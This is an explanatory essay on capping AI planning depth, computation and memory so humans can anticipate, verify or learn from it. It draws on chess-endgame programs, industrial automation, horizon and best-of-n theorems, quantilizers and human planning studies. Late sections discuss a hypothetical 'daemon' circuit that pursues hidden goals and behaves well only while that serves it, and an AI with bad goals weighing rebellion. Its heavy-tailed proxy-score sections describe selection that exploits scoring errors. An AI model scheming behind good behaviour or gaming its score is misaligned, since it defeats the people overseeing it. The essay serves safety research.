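# Limiting AI search and computation to human scale so that people can check it

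## What would be limited, and what checking means

Limiting AI to human scale means keeping a system's planning depth, computation or memory near human levels. Researchers who propose such limits expect that people could anticipate, verify and learn from the choices of a system that plans about as far ahead as they do. A system that plans much further ahead, or draws on far more stored information, may choose well for reasons nobody can follow. But a limited system loses whatever capability the extra computation would have added.

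The idea predates present-day AI. In the 1970s and 1980s Donald Michie, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, worried about control software that its operators could not understand, and he used chess endgames to study the problem. Chess is still a convenient first example because we can easily count how far ahead a program looks, and in simple endings we can prove whether each move is right or wrong.

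### Search and its caps

Search means explicitly generating and comparing possible future actions before choosing one. Search depth is the number of steps a search looks ahead. Chess programmers measure it in ply, and one ply is one move by one player. In a typical chess position, the player to move has about 35 legal moves, and the opponent has about 35 replies to each. Two ply therefore give 35 × 35 = 1,225 continuations, three ply give 42,875, four ply give about 1.5 million, and six ply give more than 1.8 billion.

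To choose among the continuations, a program gives each final position a score and works backwards. Suppose White can either capture a pawn or retreat. After the capture, Black has two replies. One leaves White a pawn ahead (+1), and the other wins White's queen, worth about nine pawns, which leaves White about eight pawns behind (−8). After the retreat, every reply leaves the game level (0). The program assumes that Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so it values the capture at −8 and the retreat at 0, and it retreats. A program limited to one ply doesn't examine Black's replies, so it takes the pawn.

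Real programs rarely examine all 1.5 million continuations, because once one reply refutes a move, they can skip the other replies to it. If moves are examined in the ideal order, this shortcut cuts the four-ply count to about 2,450 final positions without changing which move the program chooses. A limit on depth is therefore only a loose limit on the amount of calculation, and vice versa.

Some systems don't search at all. A policy network is a neural network that proposes an action directly from the current situation. It learns to do this through training, a long process that adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its proposals. One run of a network from input to output is called a forward pass. A policy network can pick a chess move in a single forward pass. A language model makes one forward pass for each token it writes, where a token is a word or piece of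 a word.

So there are several dials an engineer could turn down:

- Search depth: the program stops after a fixed number of ply.
- Rollouts: a rollout is one simulated continuation examined during a tree search. Programs that work by rollouts spend them mostly on promising moves, so a small number can still run deep in one direction.
- Running time: the program gets a second, or a minute. This cap loosens with every faster chip.
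- Memory: the designer restricts what the system can store, whether as a table of positions, as network weights or as notes it keeps while working.
- Training computation: the cap applies before anyone uses the system, and restricts how much skill gets into the network in the first place.

A cap on one dial can leave a system untouched if its strength comes from another. A policy network has a search depth of zero, so no limit on depth or rollouts weakens it, however much computation its training consumed. (Whether such a network does something like planning inside a forward pass is an empirical matter of its own.)

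### Anticipating, verifying and learning

People who want to "check" an AI system may want to anticipate its choices, verify them, or learn from them. Anticipating means predicting what the system will do. Verifying means determining, after seeing a choice and in the time available, whether it is right or at least acceptable. Learning means becoming better at the task without the system. A system is checkable if people can do at least one of these, and it matters a good deal which they can do.

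A program that factors numbers prints 83 × 97 when given 8,051. Hardly anyone could have anticipated that answer, but anyone can verify it with a minute of multiplication. Verifying it doesn't teach the reader how to factor the next number. If the program also printed that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7), the reader would learn a method and could use it to factor 9,991 unaided. By contrast, an opponent who knows the one-ply chess program's limit can anticipate that it will take the pawn, but being predictable doesn't make the move sound or instructive.

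How hard a result is to check also depends on what it claims. If a chess program finds a forced checkmate in two moves, a person can check it by playing through the replies. But checking that a move is merely the best one available means comparing it with all the alternatives, which amounts to doing the search again.

### Thompson's table

Michie's main example was a program that did no searching while it played. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had computed every position in the ending of king and queen against king and rook, working backwards from the checkmate positions, as ChessBase describes. The method is to find the positions from which the queen's side can checkmate in one move, then those in which every move by the rook's side leads to one of these, and so on until every position is labelled with its distance from mate. To play, the computer looks up the current position in the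 table and makes the move listed there. Michie gave the size as about 4 million positions, while ChessBase gives 1.9 million. ChessBase also dates the work to the early 1980s, but Michie was already writing about it in October 1977, so his date is safer.

The ending is, with few exceptions, a theoretical win for the queen, and chess masters could ordinarily count on winning it against a human defender. At a computing congress in Toronto in 1977, two International Masters played the queen's side against Thompson's table: Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion. According to Michie's account, quoted in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, they failed to win in many attempts and then wanted to know the ideas behind the defence. They could get no explanation from the program or from Thompson, because the table contained positions and moves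 but nothing resembling a goal or a theme. Michie called the missing part a "conceptual interface".

Two players at one congress are only anecdotal evidence, but others had the same trouble. *Mark Rubery Chess* retells a story from the chess journalist Frederic Friedel, who sat Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov down together at a home computer in the 1980s to try the same ending. They did not win either, though Friedel admits that the attempt was hurried and took place in a press room.

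The masters in Toronto failed mainly because they could not anticipate the table's moves, which did not fit what they knew about how human defenders behave in this ending. As for verification, a person could trust every move in the table because it was provably optimal, but could not see why it was right. For learning, the table offered the masters only more examples. Later researchers studied whether people can learn from such tables.

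Thompson's program computed very little during play. It had a search depth of zero, no rollouts and a running time of one lookup. It would have met any cap on search, but people still couldn't check its play, because of its memory alone.

### The human window

Thompson's table plays the ending perfectly. So does a program that contains only the rules of chess and searches the whole tree of continuations down to checkmate. Michie pointed out that a spectrum of equally correct programs lies between these two extremes, differing in how much they store and how much they compute during play.

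Michie asked whether a person could understand the program at each point on the spectrum, and whether a person could carry it out. Anyone could execute a printed table by looking up the position, as in a telephone directory, but nobody would understand the move they found. The pure search program has only a few lines, which are easy to understand and check for errors, but a person can't execute it because human short-term memory can hold only a few layers of move and countermove. Michie called the stretch in the middle where a person can do both the "human window". He thought designers of important systems should find out whether their task has such a window and, if so, build inside it.

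Four ways of programming the queen-against-rook ending, which van Emden and Vellino compare, mark out the range.

| Program | What it stores | What it calculates | Can a person execute it? | Can a person understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Every position with its move | One lookup | Yes | No |
| Rules that match classes of positions to moves | A rule base much smaller than the table | Tests to classify the position | Yes | Only if the classes make sense to people |
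| Rules that match classes of positions to subgames, with a search inside each | A few criteria and goals | Short searches | Yes | Yes |
| Full search | The rules of chess | The whole tree | No | Yes |

In the subgame program, a chess expert divides the ending into stages, each with an intermediate goal, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. The program recognises the stage from a few features and searches only as far as that stage's goal. This greatly reduces the computation, because search trees grow exponentially with depth. If every turn offered ten moves, one twelve-ply search would have a trillion continuations, while three four-ply searches would have 30,000 in total. The stages also let a person see the program's current goal, which is what the masters in Toronto asked for. But if the ending is divided into a very large number of tiny subgames, a person can still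 understand each one, but there are too many for anyone to carry out the whole.

Michie's two tests correspond only loosely to the three goals of checking. A person who can execute a program by hand can anticipate what it will do, given enough time, by running it first. Understanding the program lets a person judge whether its design is correct and learn from it. But verifying a particular move chosen by the full-search program still requires repeating the search, however clear the code is.

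ChessBase's *Computer chess history* gives an example of how little the output of a search may convey. The program CHESS 4.8 was defending an ending with a lone pawn against the queen of the Scottish master David Levy. The position was a theoretical draw. The program's display put Levy nine pawns ahead, but its search kept finding moves that prevented him from capturing the pawn, or allowed the capture only where stalemate would follow, so he could not win. A spectator who relied on the evaluation would have wrongly concluded that Levy was winning, even though every move the program made was correct.

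### Trading memory against time

Programmers can move along the spectrum in either direction. A searching program runs faster if it stores results it has already worked out, a technique Michie introduced in 1968 as the memo function. A table takes up less memory if the programmer compresses it, but each entry then takes extra calculation to unpack. Both techniques have diminishing returns, and van Emden and Vellino base an economic argument on this. On a graph of memory against processing, the efficient programs that can play the ending form a curve that bends towards the origin, while computers of a given price form a curve that bends the other way. The cheapest computer that can play the ending is on the price curve that just touches the program curve. The two touch near the middle, among the programs that use rules and subgames, so on this argument human-like concepts save money.

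The result is attractive to anyone who hopes that checkable systems need not be weak, but it depends on an idealised market in which memory and speed are both scarce. Any real computer can now easily store the queen-against-rook table, as van Emden and Vellino acknowledge, so programmers have no need to compromise between a complete table and a complete search. But for the whole game of chess, a complete table of an estimated 10⁵⁰ legal positions, at ten bytes each, would exceed any possible memory, and a complete search would need perhaps ten thousand bytes of code but an impossible amount of time. Every strong chess program therefore mixes stored knowledge with calculation.

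Mixing them is not enough to put a program inside the human window. Van Emden and Vellino imagine a grandmaster who consults the program Deep Fritz during a game. If the grandmaster is about to blunder, the program only has to show the opponent's best reply to make the mistake obvious. If the grandmaster has a good move in mind and the program finds a slightly better one, showing that move alone is unlikely to persuade the grandmaster. The program and the amount of search are the same in both cases, but the grandmaster can verify the advice only in the first.

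### A small program that nobody could read

Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, describes an experiment by the computer scientist Ross Quinlan that gives stronger evidence that size is not all that matters. The task was to decide, in a chess endgame of king and rook against king and knight, whether the side with the rook could force checkmate or the capture of the knight within three ply. Chess masters take up to half a minute over such a position and sometimes get it wrong.

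Quinlan used an algorithm called ID3. It takes examples with known answers, each described by a fixed list of features, and produces a decision tree, a branching sequence of tests that ends in a yes or a no. He chose 49 features and supplied 715 example positions. The computer produced a tree with 177 nodes in 34 seconds. The tree ran five times faster than Quinlan's best search program for the task, which had taken him months to write.

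The tree was small by every measure a cap would use. It ran no search and stored little, and a patient person could have worked through it by hand. But when the researchers showed it to a chess master, he could not understand any part of it. Michie's group found the same problem in other chess endings, and industrial partners found it in fault-finding for circuit boards and in process control.

In the table of four programs, Quinlan's tree belongs with the rules that match classes of positions to answers, and van Emden and Vellino cite his technique as a way of building such rules. They place those rules in the human window by reasoning from how the programs work, without a trial on players. The tree is a counterexample when the machine picks the classes itself. A person could execute it and so, slowly, anticipate it, but the master learned nothing from it. Limiting the amount of memory or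 calculation does not ensure that the steps correspond to anything in a human expert's thinking.

Michie's group wanted machine-made rules that experts could understand and check mentally. Breaking large problems into hierarchies of smaller ones seemed to help. The group used this approach to build WILLARD, a system for forecasting severe thunderstorms. It had thirty modules, each with a single decision rule, arranged about four levels deep, and it could explain its reasoning on request. Michie reports that it compared favourably with the United States' national storm forecasting centre over a number of test cases, but he gives no figures.

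He does give figures for a system that diagnosed soybean diseases, and the expert involved appears to have learned from it. Researchers at the University of Illinois asked a plant pathologist, Barry Jacobsen, for his rules for telling nineteen diseases apart, and separately had a computer derive rules from 307 diagnosed cases. On 376 new cases, Jacobsen's rules were right 83% of the time and the computer's more than 99%, which shows that readable rules derived by a computer can be more accurate than an expert's own. Jacobsen improved his rules until they reached 93%, then gave them up and adopted the computer's as his reference material. This is evidence that he found them worth using, but only indirect evidence that he learned from them, because nobody measured whether his unaided diagnoses improved.

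### The rolling mill

Michie was more concerned with machinery than with chess. His example of what happens outside the human window was a Dutch steelworks, which van Emden and Vellino describe from a 1977 report in *New Scientist*. The Hoogovens company ran a hot-strip mill, in which a slab of steel passes through a series of rollers that each make it thinner. The steel lengthens as it thins, so each set of rollers has to turn faster than the one before, and a wrong speed can bring the whole line to an extremely costly stop. Aylen, in *Megabytes for metals*, dates the first continuous computer control of such a mill to November 1962, at McLouth Steel in Michigan, and quotes a manager from the computer's manufacturer, who said that an error at one stage could grow at the next until the process ran out of control.

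At Hoogovens, human operators first controlled the speeds. The company judged their performance less than optimal and, because it had accurate mathematical models of the process, handed control to a computer. The results were still unsatisfactory, so it brought the operators back as supervisors who could override the computer when they suspected a malfunction. The operators could not understand how the line behaved under automatic control, and they tended to step in when the computer was running it more accurately than they could. They learned from this not to interfere, and then failed to step in when they needed to.

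The operators could not anticipate what the controller would do next in normal running, so they could not recognise abnormal running or verify the controller's actions in time. They could override it, but they had no basis for deciding when to do so.

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, found the same difficulty in process industries and aircraft cockpits. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person monitoring it cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules. The monitor can judge only whether the outcome looks acceptable, and that judgement is a poor standard if the company installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate. Bainbridge concluded that where people must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and criteria that they can follow, at a speed they can follow,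 even if another method would be more efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot find the step where the disagreement begins.

That is close to the modern case for human-scale limits, including the drawback. Bainbridge did not think a controller that operators can follow would be enough. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens, and operators who no longer control a process by hand gradually lose the skill to take it over. Operators still need to be attentive and practised, and a more reliable controller gives them fewer occasions to pay attention or practise.

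## Mathematical arguments for weaker optimisation

Bainbridge wanted controllers that operators could follow, whereas the mathematical arguments for weakening an optimiser concern errors in its scoring. An optimiser picks the option with the highest score, and that score may be wrong, either because the system's model of the world is inaccurate or because the score leaves out something people care about. The theorems limit the expected loss or harm in such cases, which is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. They don't include a human observer, so they prove nothing about verifying or learning, and what they imply about anticipating a system is a by-product.

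### Short horizons and inaccurate models

Suppose an agent can either take 3 points now or follow a road that has a one in ten chance of leading to a 10-point prize several steps later. The road is worth 1 point on average, so the agent should take the 3. But it doesn't know the odds and has to estimate them from two earlier trips. There is a 19% chance that at least one of those trips won the prize, in which case the agent estimates the chance of success at a half or more, values the road at 5 points or more, and chooses wrongly. With twenty such roads, there is a 98.5% chance that at least one looks better than the 3 points. An agent that ignores everything beyond the next step takes the 3 points whatever its data, but it would also do so if a road really were worth 20.

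*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) proves a theorem about this trade-off. It uses the standard model of step-by-step decisions, the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in one of S states and picks one of A actions. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

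The planning horizon is how far into the future the agent counts consequences when it chooses. It enters through a discount factor, which shrinks the weight of a reward with every step of delay. A discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to a horizon of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 steps, and 0.99 to 100 steps. The problem itself has a true horizon H, and the agent plans with a horizon h that may be shorter. It knows the rewards, none of which is negative, but it has to estimate the transition probabilities from n observations of each action in each state. In terms of horizons, the bound is

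loss ≤ (H − h)R + 2h²R × √( log(2SAP/δ) / 2n )

and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The loss is the value that the agent's policy gives up compared with the best possible policy, in the state where the gap is widest. R is the largest possible reward. P is the number of policies that could be optimal at horizon h under some set of transition probabilities.

The term (H − h)R covers what the agent may lose by giving too little weight to distant rewards, even with a perfect model. It falls to zero as h approaches H. The term with the square root covers the loss from an inaccurate model. It grows with the square of the planning horizon and shrinks as data accumulate. It also grows with P, because an agent that compares more policies is more likely to find one that looks good by accident, as with the twenty roads. P enters the formula because the proof limits the chance that the model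 badly misjudges a given policy for a given state and action, then adds up these chances over all the combinations.

Suppose a problem has ten states, two actions, rewards of at most 1 and a true horizon of 100 steps, and we calculate the bound at 95% confidence, counting all 1,024 possible policies. The bound is lowest at a planning horizon of about 3 steps with 1,000 observations of each action in each state, and at about 30 steps with 100,000, because the best horizon in this formula grows with the square root of the number of observations. These guarantees are weak, since the bound is about 98.5 with the smaller data set and 85 with the larger, and no policy can lose more than 100 anyway. The theorem shows the direction of the trade-off but little about its size, though Jiang and colleagues also found in simulations that an intermediate horizon worked best and that it lengthened with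 more data.

The best horizon depends on how good the model is, not on how far ahead people plan, so an agent with enough data should plan further ahead than any person. In *POMRL* (2022), which builds on the same theorem, better prior knowledge also lengthens the best horizon. If the model is accurate, there are no model errors for a short horizon to limit, so all it can do is save computation. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, shows that how much worse the plans then become depends on the structure of the task. This argument therefore supports a cap only while models are poor. They often still are, as in *HaM-World* (2026), where planning between 6 and 14 steps ahead worked best on four simulated control tasks. Accuracy is also harder to define than the theorem suggests. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*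 (2026), the learned model that best predicted the next step was the worst of three for long-range planning.

Jiang and colleagues prove that lengthening an agent's planning horizon can add policies to the set that could be optimal but never removes any. At the shortest horizon, the set contains only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in every state, unless there are ties. With ten states and two actions, it includes at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies once the horizon is long enough. A person who knows what the agent wants, but not what it believes about the world, can therefore predict a one-step agent exactly but can rule out fewer policies as the horizon grows. The theorem does not give the speed of that growth, and the number of policies does not measure how hard they are for a person to tell apart.

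### Picking the best of n

The agent on the twenty roads went wrong by picking the option with the highest estimated value, and the more options it compared, the more of the winner's estimated value came from error. Any system that selects on a proxy reward, a measured score standing in for what people want, can go wrong in the same way. The simplest such system is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers to a question, a scoring program rates them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. A larger n means more optimisation pressure, which is how strongly a process selects for high scores.

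Researchers usually measure how far this selection moves the output from the base distribution, that is, from what the model would write without selection. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over the selected outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more probable selection has made them. For best-of-n the formula is

divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It follows from a short calculation. Rank all possible answers by score and let u be the share of answers that score lower than a given one. For an unselected answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n falls below some value x only if all n candidates do, which has probability xⁿ, so the best of n has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹ at u. The logarithm of this density is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u for the winning answer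 is −1/n, and the formula follows.

For n = 10, the divergence is 2.303 − 0.9, or about 1.4 nats. For n = 1,000, it is 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats, which is only about four times as much for a hundred times as many candidates.

The calculation assumes that no two answers tie. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as an upper bound, and the true divergence can be far below it. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives the example of a model that has only two possible answers and writes each half the time. Selection can at most make the better answer certain, which doubles its probability, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats. The formula's value keeps rising with n, so the gap between it and the true divergence grows without limit.

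Best-of-n also cannot make any answer more than n times as likely as it is in a single attempt, because an answer can be selected only if it is among the n candidates. If the model writes a dangerous answer once in a million attempts, best-of-10 returns one at most ten times in a million.

### When more selection hurts

Whether heavier selection does harm depends on the errors in the score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy score as an answer's true value plus an error. If value and error are independent and follow the same bell curve, on average half of any excess in the score reflects true value, so an answer that scores 4 points above the mean is typically 2 points better than the mean. Selecting harder then keeps improving the answers, and capping n, the number of answers sampled, would make them worse.

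The result changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. Financial returns have heavy tails. As a crude example, suppose a program grades essays fairly well, but one essay in 10,000 triggers a fault that adds a random bonus of between a thousand and a million points. Best-of-10 selects an essay with a faulty grade about once in a thousand times, and otherwise selects a better essay than random choice would. Among 100,000 essays, about ten trigger the fault, and the one with the largest bonus gets the top grade. The bonus is unrelated to the quality of the writing, so that essay is about as good as one picked at random.

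Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of the answers above a threshold falls back to that of an unselected answer in the limit as the threshold rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Extreme selection is then no worse on average than no selection, but it loses the whole benefit that moderate selection would have brought.

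Developers who train language models on human ratings commonly add a penalty for divergence from the original model, hoping to keep the new model where the score is reliable. This can fail completely when the score's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose that once in a billion attempts, the original model produces an answer whose score is too high by at least a million points. A new model that produces such answers once in a thousand attempts, and otherwise copies the original, gains at least 1,000 points on average. Its divergence from the original is only about 0.013 nats, less than a hundredth of that of best-of-10. Yet it has made those answers a million times more likely, whereas best-of-10 can make an answer at most ten times more likely. A cap on the number of candidates therefore limits rare answers with very large errors much more strictly than a cap on divergence does.

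Current scoring programs may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of texts from language models or at random and scored them with two open reward models. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts with abnormally high scores and found none high enough to matter, though there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, too many for anyone to search them all. Experimenters have nevertheless seen true quality decline under heavy selection. Kwa and colleagues think that the error in those cases was not independent of quality. They construct an example in which the score is right on average at every level of quality, but only middling answers get noisy scores. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling answers, so selecting harder stops helping.

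One remedy is to cap the score. This removes the heavy tail but can create a new fault. If a stock-trading program's measured profits have a ceiling and a floor, it has no incentive to pursue gains above the ceiling or to keep a loss at the floor from becoming ruinous.

A designer can't use these theorems to choose n without knowing the tail of the error distribution and how the errors depend on quality. The theorems also don't account for readers checking the results. A reader who can spot the essay with the faulty grade can discard it and keep selecting as strongly as she likes, so the argument for selecting less is strongest for results that nobody can verify.

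### Quantilizers

Best-of-n limits how much selection can raise the probability of any single answer. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a design she called a quantilizer on this limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the work, which she presented at a workshop in 2016. A quantilizer uses a proxy score, a fraction q and a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each action in the same situation. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

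Its guarantee takes two lines to prove. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything below the top fraction q and scales up the rest so that the probabilities add up to 1. Q(a) is therefore D(a)/q for the actions it keeps and zero for the others, and never more than D(a)/q. (An action on the borderline gets something in between.) If c(a) is a hidden cost of action a, zero or positive, that the score leaves out, then

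expected cost = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

Nobody needs to know what c is, so the guarantee covers harms that the designers never thought of.

Suppose the base distribution is the cost-cutting plans a factory's staff might write, and one in 10,000 of these plans would lead to an accident costing $1 million. A plan picked at random then has an expected accident cost of $100. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the tenth of plans with the highest predicted savings. Skipping safety checks saves money, so in the worst case all the dangerous plans are in that tenth. The quantilizer then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking a dangerous plan, which raises the expected accident cost tenfold to $1,000. A maximiser picks the plan with the highest predicted savings. If that is one of the dangerous plans, the expected accident cost is $1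 million.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better under the same limit. A system that chose some action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does would break the limit if that action were the only harmful one. The best strategy within the limit is to start with the highest-scoring actions and raise each to 1/q times its base probability until the total reaches 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

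The same inequality helps people anticipate a quantilizer's behaviour to some extent. Any kind of behaviour with probability p under the base distribution has probability at most p/q under the quantilizer. If people in a given job do something once in a thousand times, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does it at most once in a hundred. Observers still can't predict which plan it will pick, since it picks at random, but they can put an upper limit on how often it will surprise them. The inequality doesn't help with verification, because a plan from the top tenth is no easier to judge than one proposed by a maximiser.

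### The trouble with the base distribution

A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution, and nobody can write down a distribution of safe actions. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considers substituting a language model trained on human writing and prompted to describe how a good person would do the task. The model may instead imitate someone who only thinks they are good. As q shrinks, the quantilizer picks less likely plans, which may come from the model imitating a very capable but reckless person, or something that doesn't resemble a person at all. Jermyn concludes that whatever makes the system more powerful than its base also makes it less safe.

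The method also takes a lot of computation. A system needs about a thousand samples to find one action in the top thousandth, which gives a divergence of only log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Jermyn expects developers to get more capability for their money from larger models.

The guarantee also assumes that the proxy score errs only by overstating how good an action is. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examined scores that can also understate it. Suppose half of all ordinary actions do 100 points of hidden good and the other half do 100 points of hidden harm. These effects cancel out across the base distribution, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep only the harmful half and lose 100 points on average. A weaker guarantee holds if there is a limit on how much the score can understate, but there is no guarantee without one. If the score can understate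 without limit but can overstate only by a fixed amount, either plain imitation or plain maximising has the better guarantee. The paper's small tests did not follow the theory closely. Quantilizers beat maximisers in all three games, but they clearly beat imitation in only one, where they had no guarantee.

MIRI's summary includes the objection to milder designs in general that a system aiming only for a good enough result might build a maximiser to achieve it. A quantilizer would rarely do so if such delegation is rare in its base distribution, so here too the safety comes from the base distribution.

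### Repeated decisions

Taylor's bound applies to a single choice, and it multiplies when choices repeat. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make any one action ten times as likely as usual, a particular pair of actions a hundred times as likely over two separate decisions, and a particular sequence ten billion times as likely over ten. If the harm of a sequence is the sum of the harms of its steps, the total is still at most ten times the base total, but it can exceed that if the harm comes from the combination of steps.

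An accounts program might choose each payment with a separate quantilizer. Suppose paying $9,000 to a certain supplier is normal and makes up a tenth of the base distribution. If that payment has the highest score, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks it every time. Fifty such payments in a row empty the account, although a clerk drawing from the base distribution would make them with probability 1 in 10⁵⁰. A supervisor who approved the payments one at a time would have no reason to stop any of them. This is a problem for human checking as much as for the theorem, because people can be able to check every step without being able to check the overall plan.

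The designer can restore the bound by quantilizing whole plans, so that the program picks at random from the top tenth of complete payment schedules. But the program then has to rank whole plans in advance, and the base distribution has to describe how people behave over months. Good long plans may be so rare in that distribution that sampling hardly ever finds one.

The reference page *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and Forethought, a research organisation, considers how to train one an open problem. Forethought favours the proposal in its *Risk-Averse AIs*, which is to train systems to value each additional unit of resources less than the one before, so that they would take $40 for certain over a 50% chance of $100. An AI with bad goals might then accept a modest, reliable payment instead of gambling on a rebellion. Such a system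 still maximises, and its restraint comes from its preferences. Neither quantilization nor risk aversion limits the amount of reasoning behind a choice, so neither makes that reasoning easier to follow.

### What scarce computation selects for

Limits on horizon and selection restrict how a finished system chooses. A cap on computation can also affect which procedure a designer ends up with, because training or search has to find one that fits under the cap. In *Open question* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers an extreme version of this. He asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a "daemon", a part with goals of its own that solves the problem only because doing so currently serves those goals. A circuit here is a fixed network of elementary logic operations, and its size is the number of operations.

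Christiano's intuition is that the smallest circuit that solves a problem could not be a daemon. Before answering, a daemon must work out whether giving a good answer serves its goals. As long as it behaves well, the result of this reasoning is always "yes". A smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and go straight to the problem. It would give the same answers and could never decide to stop giving them. If this is right, limiting computation makes a system safer because it leaves no room for ulterior motives. Christiano suspected that daemons result from too much computation, at least for idealised predictors that can run programs of any length.

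He could not prove it. The natural proof would give a method for building the smaller circuit from any circuit with a daemon. But the smaller circuit might exist without anyone being able to find it, because the daemon's reasoning may be so entangled with the useful work, or so thoroughly encrypted, that no efficient method could separate the two.

A follow-up post in 2019, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, gave a reason to expect the opposite answer for some tasks. Suppose a circuit has to play many different games well. Storing a strategy for each game would take an enormous circuit, whereas one compact learning procedure that works out a strategy for whichever game comes up may take far fewer operations. The smallest circuit then contains an optimiser, and the circuit's small size does not guarantee that this optimiser has the goal its designers intended. Christiano thought that the question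 had little direct importance, because practical training methods favour simple procedures as well as fast ones, but that it resembled more important problems.

Even if Christiano's intuition is correct, it is awkward for people who want to follow a system's reasoning. Selection for small size removes every step that the output doesn't need, including a daemon's scheming and any step that is there only to help a reader. For example, a program can test whether 64 is a power of two by halving it until it reaches 1, which anyone can follow. It can also do so with a single comparison, by checking that 64 and 63, which are 1000000 and 0111111 in binary, have no 1 in the same place. For a positive whole number and the number just below it, this happens only when the larger is a power of two. The comparison is faster, but a reader who sees it without an explanation will probably not know what it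 is for. A reader who has the explanation can verify the method, but selection for small size would remove the explanation from the program.

Quinlan's tree of 177 nodes was compact in the same way, and a chess master could not understand it, but the subgame program for the queen ending has stages and goals that a person can name. A designer who wants such steps has to ask for them separately from the score and allow enough computation for them. If computation is tightly capped and training selects only on the score, it will tend to drop them. The same pressure applies to a language model's computation within a forward pass, which is limited by circuit depth.

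## Measurements and models of limited human planning

The theorems on planning horizons tie the best horizon to the quality of a system's model, so a designer can't get a figure for "human scale" from them. That figure has to come from measurements of people, which are hard to make because a player's move doesn't show how far ahead the player looked. Psychologists instead write a program with limited planning, adjust it until its moves resemble one person's, and use the program's planning depth as an estimate of that person's. Nearly all of this work is relevant to anticipating what an AI will do, but only indirectly, because it tests how well programs predict people rather than the reverse.

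### Four in a row

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed measurement. It uses a game simpler than chess, where researchers have struggled to model individual players, but more complex than the usual laboratory tasks, which are too small for anyone to plan deeply. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions.

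Their model chooses a move as follows:

1. Occasionally it lapses and moves at random.
2. Otherwise it ignores some of the patterns on the board, each with a fixed probability, as a player might fail to notice a row of three.
3. It scores a position by counting the patterns it has noticed (pieces near the centre, two kinds of pair, threes and fours), multiplying each count by a weight, subtracting the opponent's total and adding random noise.
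4. It builds a tree of continuations. In each round it follows the best line of play it has found so far for both sides, adds the possible next moves at the end of that line, and prunes those that score much worse than the best one. It then works backwards through the tree, as a chess program does.
5. After each round it stops with a fixed probability and plays the move with the highest value.

The model has ten parameters: five pattern weights, an adjustment for whose turn it is, and the rates or thresholds for lapsing, overlooking, pruning and stopping. The researchers estimated all ten separately for each participant. For 40 people who played each other without a time limit, the model correctly predicted 40.8% of the moves held back from the fitting, far more than random guessing would.

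Van Opheusden and colleagues define planning depth as the length of the best line when their model's search stops, averaged over 5,482 positions from real games. The model matched individual participants best at a depth of 4 to 6 ply, or two to three moves by each side.

### How firm the number is

Participants' own accounts and earlier studies suggested shallower planning than the model did. The model may overstate depth for two reasons. Its noise adds up along each line, so only the first few moves form a concrete plan. It also stops at random, often long after its choice has settled, whereas people tend to stop when more thought is unlikely to change their minds. When the researchers gave the model a similar stopping rule, its estimated depth fell, but researchers can't determine a person's stopping threshold from moves alone. According to *People use fast and flat simulation to reason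 about new games*, the fitted model expands its tree 636 times on average before it moves. A player is unlikely to consider that many positions consciously.

Two checks that don't rely on which moves people chose suggest that people build some kind of tree. The size of the model's search helped predict how long participants took over each move (average correlation 0.35). In a separate eye-tracking experiment with ten participants, the squares people looked at overlapped with those the model searched (average correlation 0.54). This link was strongest for the next move or two but was still detectable seven moves into the model's best line.

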